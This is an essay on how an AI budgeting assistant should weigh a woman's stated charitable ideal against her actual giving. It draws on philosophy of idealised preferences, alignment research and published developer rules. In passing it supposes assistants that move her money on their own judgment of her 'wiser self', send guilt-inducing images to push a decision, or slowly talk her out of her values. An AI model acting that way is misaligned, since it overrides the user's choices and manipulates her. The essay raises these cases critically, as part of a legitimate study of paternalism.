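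Sobel (1994) concludes in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that we can't make sense of a person's good as whatever she would prefer with full information. According to Murphy (1999), Sobel argues that the limitations this approach removes help shape how we value things. The woman may treasure an evening at a restaurant with her father partly because she doesn't know how many more they will have. Someone who knew everything might not value it in the same way. Murphy also reports that Rosati doubts such a person's desires would have any authority over the one who has to live the life. Loeb (1995) thinks philosophers should abandon the approach, partly because a person's informed desires can depend on how she received the information.

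Some philosophers try to bridge the gap between the fully informed person and the actual one by asking what the first would want the second to want. This is an improvement, because a version of the woman who knew that the boiler would last ten years would not need an emergency fund but could still advise the real woman to keep one. It doesn't help much, though, if the adviser from Malawi and the adviser from the aunt's sofa disagree.

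Acting on the advice can also change the standard by which she judges it. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes someone who will prefer being unmarried if he marries, and prefer being married if he doesn't. The woman could be in the same position. After a year of giving £300 she might wish she had saved for a deposit on a flat, and after a year of giving £30 she might be ashamed of the taxis. Yudkowsky would call this "muddle". An assistant that waited to see what she endorsed would find her dissatisfied either way.

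A defender of idealisation can look for what the different versions have in common. If the assistant imagined ten ways she might learn more, and in nine of them she gave between 3 and 15 per cent, it would have some reason to think that £30 is too little, but no reason to settle on £300. But the assistant can only guess what she would learn in Malawi. People who guess at someone's true self tend to find their own values in it, and a model trained on human writing may well do the same.

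The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden raise a more basic objection in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They argue that many economists picture a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychology, and assume that removing the biases would reveal what this agent wants. But psychologists haven't shown that such an agent exists. Špecián asks how informed a person must be before her choices count, and Edelman and colleagues add that this can't be settled by her preferences alone.

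The assistant could correct this woman's arithmetic, remind her of her subscriptions and tell her which charities waste money. She might then give somewhat more or less. But even if she knew all the facts and reasoned perfectly, she could still give either 1 per cent or 10. If the choice between those amounts depends only on how much strangers matter to her, removing errors won't show which one reflects her true preferences.

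Even if someone has no consistent preferences underneath, we can still tell that some ways of helping them are better than others. Arbital gives the example of a person who prefers onions to pineapple on his pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A friend could offer him all three at once, give him the one he would enjoy most, or let him choose and only make sure that the pizza isn't poisonous. It would be less helpful to refuse him pizza until his preferences became consistent, to bring the friend's own favourite, or, if he is a vegetarian, to bring pepperoni because it would taste best to him.

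### Splitting the difference

A compromise between her conduct and her ideal would put the donation at £165. Hanson favours this sort of peace between the parts of a person. As with Wei Dai's mathematician, though, nothing in her mind determines how much each part should count.

She could also exploit the rule by overstating her ideal. If the assistant always averaged what she says and what she does, she would have to profess 19 per cent to get a donation of 10 per cent. And £165 could be too much for the woman who wants a deposit and too little for the one who thinks she owes a tenth.

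Arbital describes two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron. One says 9.1 × 10<sup>−28</sup> grams and the other says 9.1 × 10<sup>−34</sup>. Neither would accept 9.1 × 10<sup>−31</sup> as a compromise, but they might agree on an experiment. Similarly, the woman might try £165 for three months to find out whether she misses the money. That is a better reason to choose £165 than the fact that it is halfway.

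### Showing her the figures

The assistant doesn't have to settle the matter by itself. It could tell her that she gave £360 last year, that she has said she ought to give £3,600, and that the difference is about what she spent on taxis and takeaway meals. It could then ask whether she wants to give more, carry on as she is, or change her aim. It should ask on an ordinary weekday rather than right after a charity appeal or an expensive weekend.

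If she chose £300, the assistant would show her which parts of the budget had to shrink and set up the payment. She could cancel at any time, but the cancellation would take effect a week later. The delay would protect her from a moment's temptation, as the phone limits did, and she could still back out if her ideal turned out to be mistaken. After three months the assistant would show her how it had gone and ask again.

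A rough calculation shows when asking is worthwhile. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that she would want to give £300 after thinking it over, and a 60 per cent chance that she would want to give £30. Suppose also that the wrong budget is as bad for her as losing £100 a month. Following her conduct (£30) then costs her £40 a month on average, and following her ideal (£300) costs her £60. If the assistant asks and she gives the wrong answer one time in five, the average cost is £20, though asking also takes a few minutes of her time. Asking is therefore better unless she would answer wrongly about two times in five or more. It wouldn't be worth asking about her usual brand of milk, because a mistake would hardly matter to her.

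She might well give the wrong answer. People want to look good to an assistant too, or to themselves, so she may say £300 and cancel it a week later. She may also close the message without reading it. And she would probably respond differently to "You gave £360 to people who needed it" than to "You gave a tenth of what you say you should", though both describe the same year.

Her answer on the day is therefore less informative than what she does afterwards. If, a year later, she is still giving £300 without reminders and with a cancel button she can easily see, we have good reason to think the ideal was her own. If she raises the payment every January and cancels it every February, she may have a problem with self-control, or she may enjoy making the resolution more than keeping it. The assistant could then suggest £90 a month and see whether that lasts.

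### She didn't ask for a conscience

Someone could object that she wanted help with a budget, and that giving her moral supervision instead is paternalism, or interfering with a person's choices for her own good. The objection is strongest against an assistant that moves £270 a month because an imaginary, wiser version of her would approve. But even a polite question about charity can feel like a reproach.

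Yudkowsky shares some of this worry. He thinks a person shouldn't extrapolate a friend's volition past the point where the friend would readily agree, because our guesses are unreliable and we are too fond of running other people's lives. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He allows exceptions, such as parents with their children. He also doesn't think it would help Fred to give him a genie that warns him about a deadly wish and then grants it anyway. A monthly donation is much less dangerous than a genie, so the rule for friends seems right here.

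The best reply to the charge of paternalism is that the assistant can't avoid influencing her, because she has asked it to fill in every line of her budget. If it writes £30 without comment, it has decided on her behalf that her habits outrank her stated aim, and she never agreed to that either. If it asks her, it applies a standard she supplied, takes away no options, and drops the matter if she says no. An assistant that noticed how much wine she buys and mentioned the risk to her liver would be applying a standard of its own, unless she had said she wanted to drink less.

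This reply works only if the assistant is prepared for either answer. We could test this by seeing how it responds if she says that 10 per cent was a silly figure and she would rather give 2. If it helps her set up a payment of £60 as readily as one of £300, its question was sincere. If it sends her a photograph of a hungry child, it was using her own words to push her towards a conclusion it had already reached.

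### A good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that researchers are wrong to make a person's preferences the target, whether revealed or professed. Preferences are useful evidence, but they change over time, and people construct them from reasons and values. People may also have no preference between two options because the values involved are hard to compare, which a single score for each option cannot represent.

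They don't object to such scores in every case. When someone buys groceries or plans a journey, she usually knows how to weigh quality against price, or comfort against time. A budget starts out as this kind of task, but stops being one when the assistant has to weigh a stranger's malaria treatment against her father's birthday.

For an assistant that helps with every part of a person's life, they propose that developers aim for the ideal of a good assistant. This assistant admits that it is unsure what the person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision and doesn't pretend to know which option is better. It understands that her values can take priority over her immediate requests, and it lets those values develop without manipulating them. It also respects other people and might refuse a request to harm them.

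Developers would build one by training a model to match people's judgements about what good assistance looks like. The model would still learn each user's preferences, but as information for helping her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that existing methods already do some of this, since raters judge whether answers are helpful, harmless and truthful. They argue for the approach and propose a research programme, but they don't test whether people are better off with such an assistant.

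In the woman's case, their ideal is very close to showing her the gap and letting her decide. It explains why the assistant should do this without first finding her true preference, just as a good accountant can serve clients without a theory of the self. But it doesn't fully settle the dispute, because two sensible people could agree that an assistant should respect her values and still disagree about whether 10 per cent is one of them.

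Edelman and colleagues would have the assistant record her reasons along with her choices. A ranking that puts £300 above £30 doesn't show why she prefers it. If she gives a tenth of her pay as a religious duty, the donation should rise to £360 when her monthly pay rises to £3,600. If she picked £300 because it pays for one child's schooling, the donation should stay at £300. If she feels she owes help to people poorer than herself, a large pay rise might mean she should give more than a tenth. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that such models of people's values are still mostly theoretical.

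### Talking it through

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* tests a method for finding out her reasons by having her discuss examples. The user starts by naming a value, such as respect. The system sorts recordings of an agent's behaviour into groups and shows her a typical one from each. She says whether each is respectful and why. A language model then guesses which features she is relying on and suggests others she might consider. If this changes her mind, she can go back over the examples.

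Next, the system looks for the case it finds hardest to judge. It estimates the probability *p*<sub>1</sub> that she would call a case respectful and the probability *p*<sub>0</sub> that she wouldn't, and calculates its uncertainty as

*U* = 1 − |*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>|.

The uncertainty is 0.2 when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.9 when they are 0.55 and 0.45, so the system asks her about the second case. It repeats this until the uncertainty is low enough, then uses the whole conversation to judge new cases.

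In the first study, 21 people judged whether a simulated farm worker was behaving respectfully as it picked apples among other workers' orchards. After the full dialogue, the system matched their later judgements 68 per cent of the time, adjusted for how common each judgement was. The figure was 59 per cent when people explained their judgements but got no guesses or suggestions in return. In the second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The figures were 65 and 53 per cent, but with so few people the difference could more easily be due to chance.

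Since guessing would be right about half the time, these results are too weak to justify trusting an AI with someone's bank account. The studies used GPT-3.5, an old model, so a current one might do better. In the car study, a simple program that learned from 30 of a person's choices, without any conversation, was right 79 per cent of the time. Its advantage may have come partly from seeing more examples, since the dialogue used only six. In the farm study, the same kind of program was right 59 per cent of the time, probably because people's ideas of respect varied more and were harder to learn from choices alone.

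The dialogue also changed what it was meant to measure, because several participants revised their definition of respect after the system suggested features they hadn't thought of. They may have been discovering what they cared about or agreeing with a fluent system. The researchers collected the judgements shortly after the conversation, so they can't say whether people still held the new definitions a week later.

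Such a conversation could reveal what the woman counts as giving, which her bank records don't show. The assistant might ask about a month in which she gave £30 to charity and sent £150 to a cousin who had lost his job. If she says the £150 was also giving, then some of the gap between her ideal and her conduct comes from the assistant's narrow definition of charity. But if the assistant suggested this to her first, she may just be accepting a convenient excuse.

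### Limits on influence

*Constructive Alignment* starts from this difficulty. In its account, preferences are layered, from passing urges to lasting values. They change over time and are partly produced by the interaction that draws them out. So an assistant that asks the woman about charity also influences what she thinks about it. The paper therefore separates what the AI does, such as moving £300, from how it presents information and options.

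It proposes that an AI should try to improve a person's wellbeing while staying within five limits. The AI shouldn't cause lasting conflict between her urges, goals and values. She should be able to endorse the outcome later. The AI shouldn't change her preferences too much or too fast. It shouldn't make her factual beliefs less accurate. The less sure the AI is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

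To apply the limit on influence, the AI predicts how her preferences would develop with its help and under some baseline, such as a plain spreadsheet, and measures the distance between the two. Suppose that with the spreadsheet she would keep thinking for three months that she ought to give 10 per cent. With a chatty assistant that praises her restaurant choices, her figure would fall to 9 per cent in the first month, 8 in the second and 6 in the third. The distances are 1, 2 and 4 points, or 7 in total. If the rules allow at most 3 points in any month and 6 overall, the assistant exceeds both limits and has to behave differently.

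This rule would catch an assistant that slowly talked her out of her ideal. It would also catch one that gave her a good argument for a lower figure, since it measures only how far she moves, regardless of why. The result also depends on the baseline. Compared with a human financial adviser, who might also have told her to save first, the assistant may have hardly influenced her. The paper acknowledges that the right baseline depends on the context, and that a baseline of not intervening can protect a harmful pattern such as addiction.

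The paper reports no tests and deliberately leaves open the measurements and the size of each limit. Its contribution is to show that asking her isn't neutral. A developer who chooses to show her the gap still has to decide how often the assistant may raise the subject and in what words, and should check whether users' ideals drift after a few months with it.

### What the developers' rules say

Two large AI companies have published rules that bear on the woman's budget. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. The February 2025 edition told the assistant to be willing to point out when a request might conflict with the user's longer-term goals, and then to respect the user's decision without preaching. It also said that the assistant was there to help the user and not flatter them. A revision in October 2025 discouraged behaviour that could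 isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. Of the five policies, the Model Spec comes closest to the one that shows the woman the gap and lets her decide.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, leans further towards idealisation. It says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is engaging, and should consider people's long-term wellbeing as well as their immediate wishes. It says users' reliance on Claude is acceptable if they would endorse it on reflection. But it tells Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and it criticises paternalism and moralising. An assistant that followed it could consider what the woman would endorse when deciding whether to bring up the donation, but would still leave the amount to her.

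Edelman and colleagues criticise this way of guiding AI, including the Model Spec, because the rules state values in ordinary language and rely on the model to interpret them. Developers then have to keep patching the rules when a vague principle fails in a new situation. In this case, the assistant has to judge whether "I should give 10 per cent" is a longer-term goal or just something she said. Bringing it up would be odd if she said it once, while complaining about a billionaire, but if she has said it every January for six years, it would be odder to fill in £30 without mentioning it.
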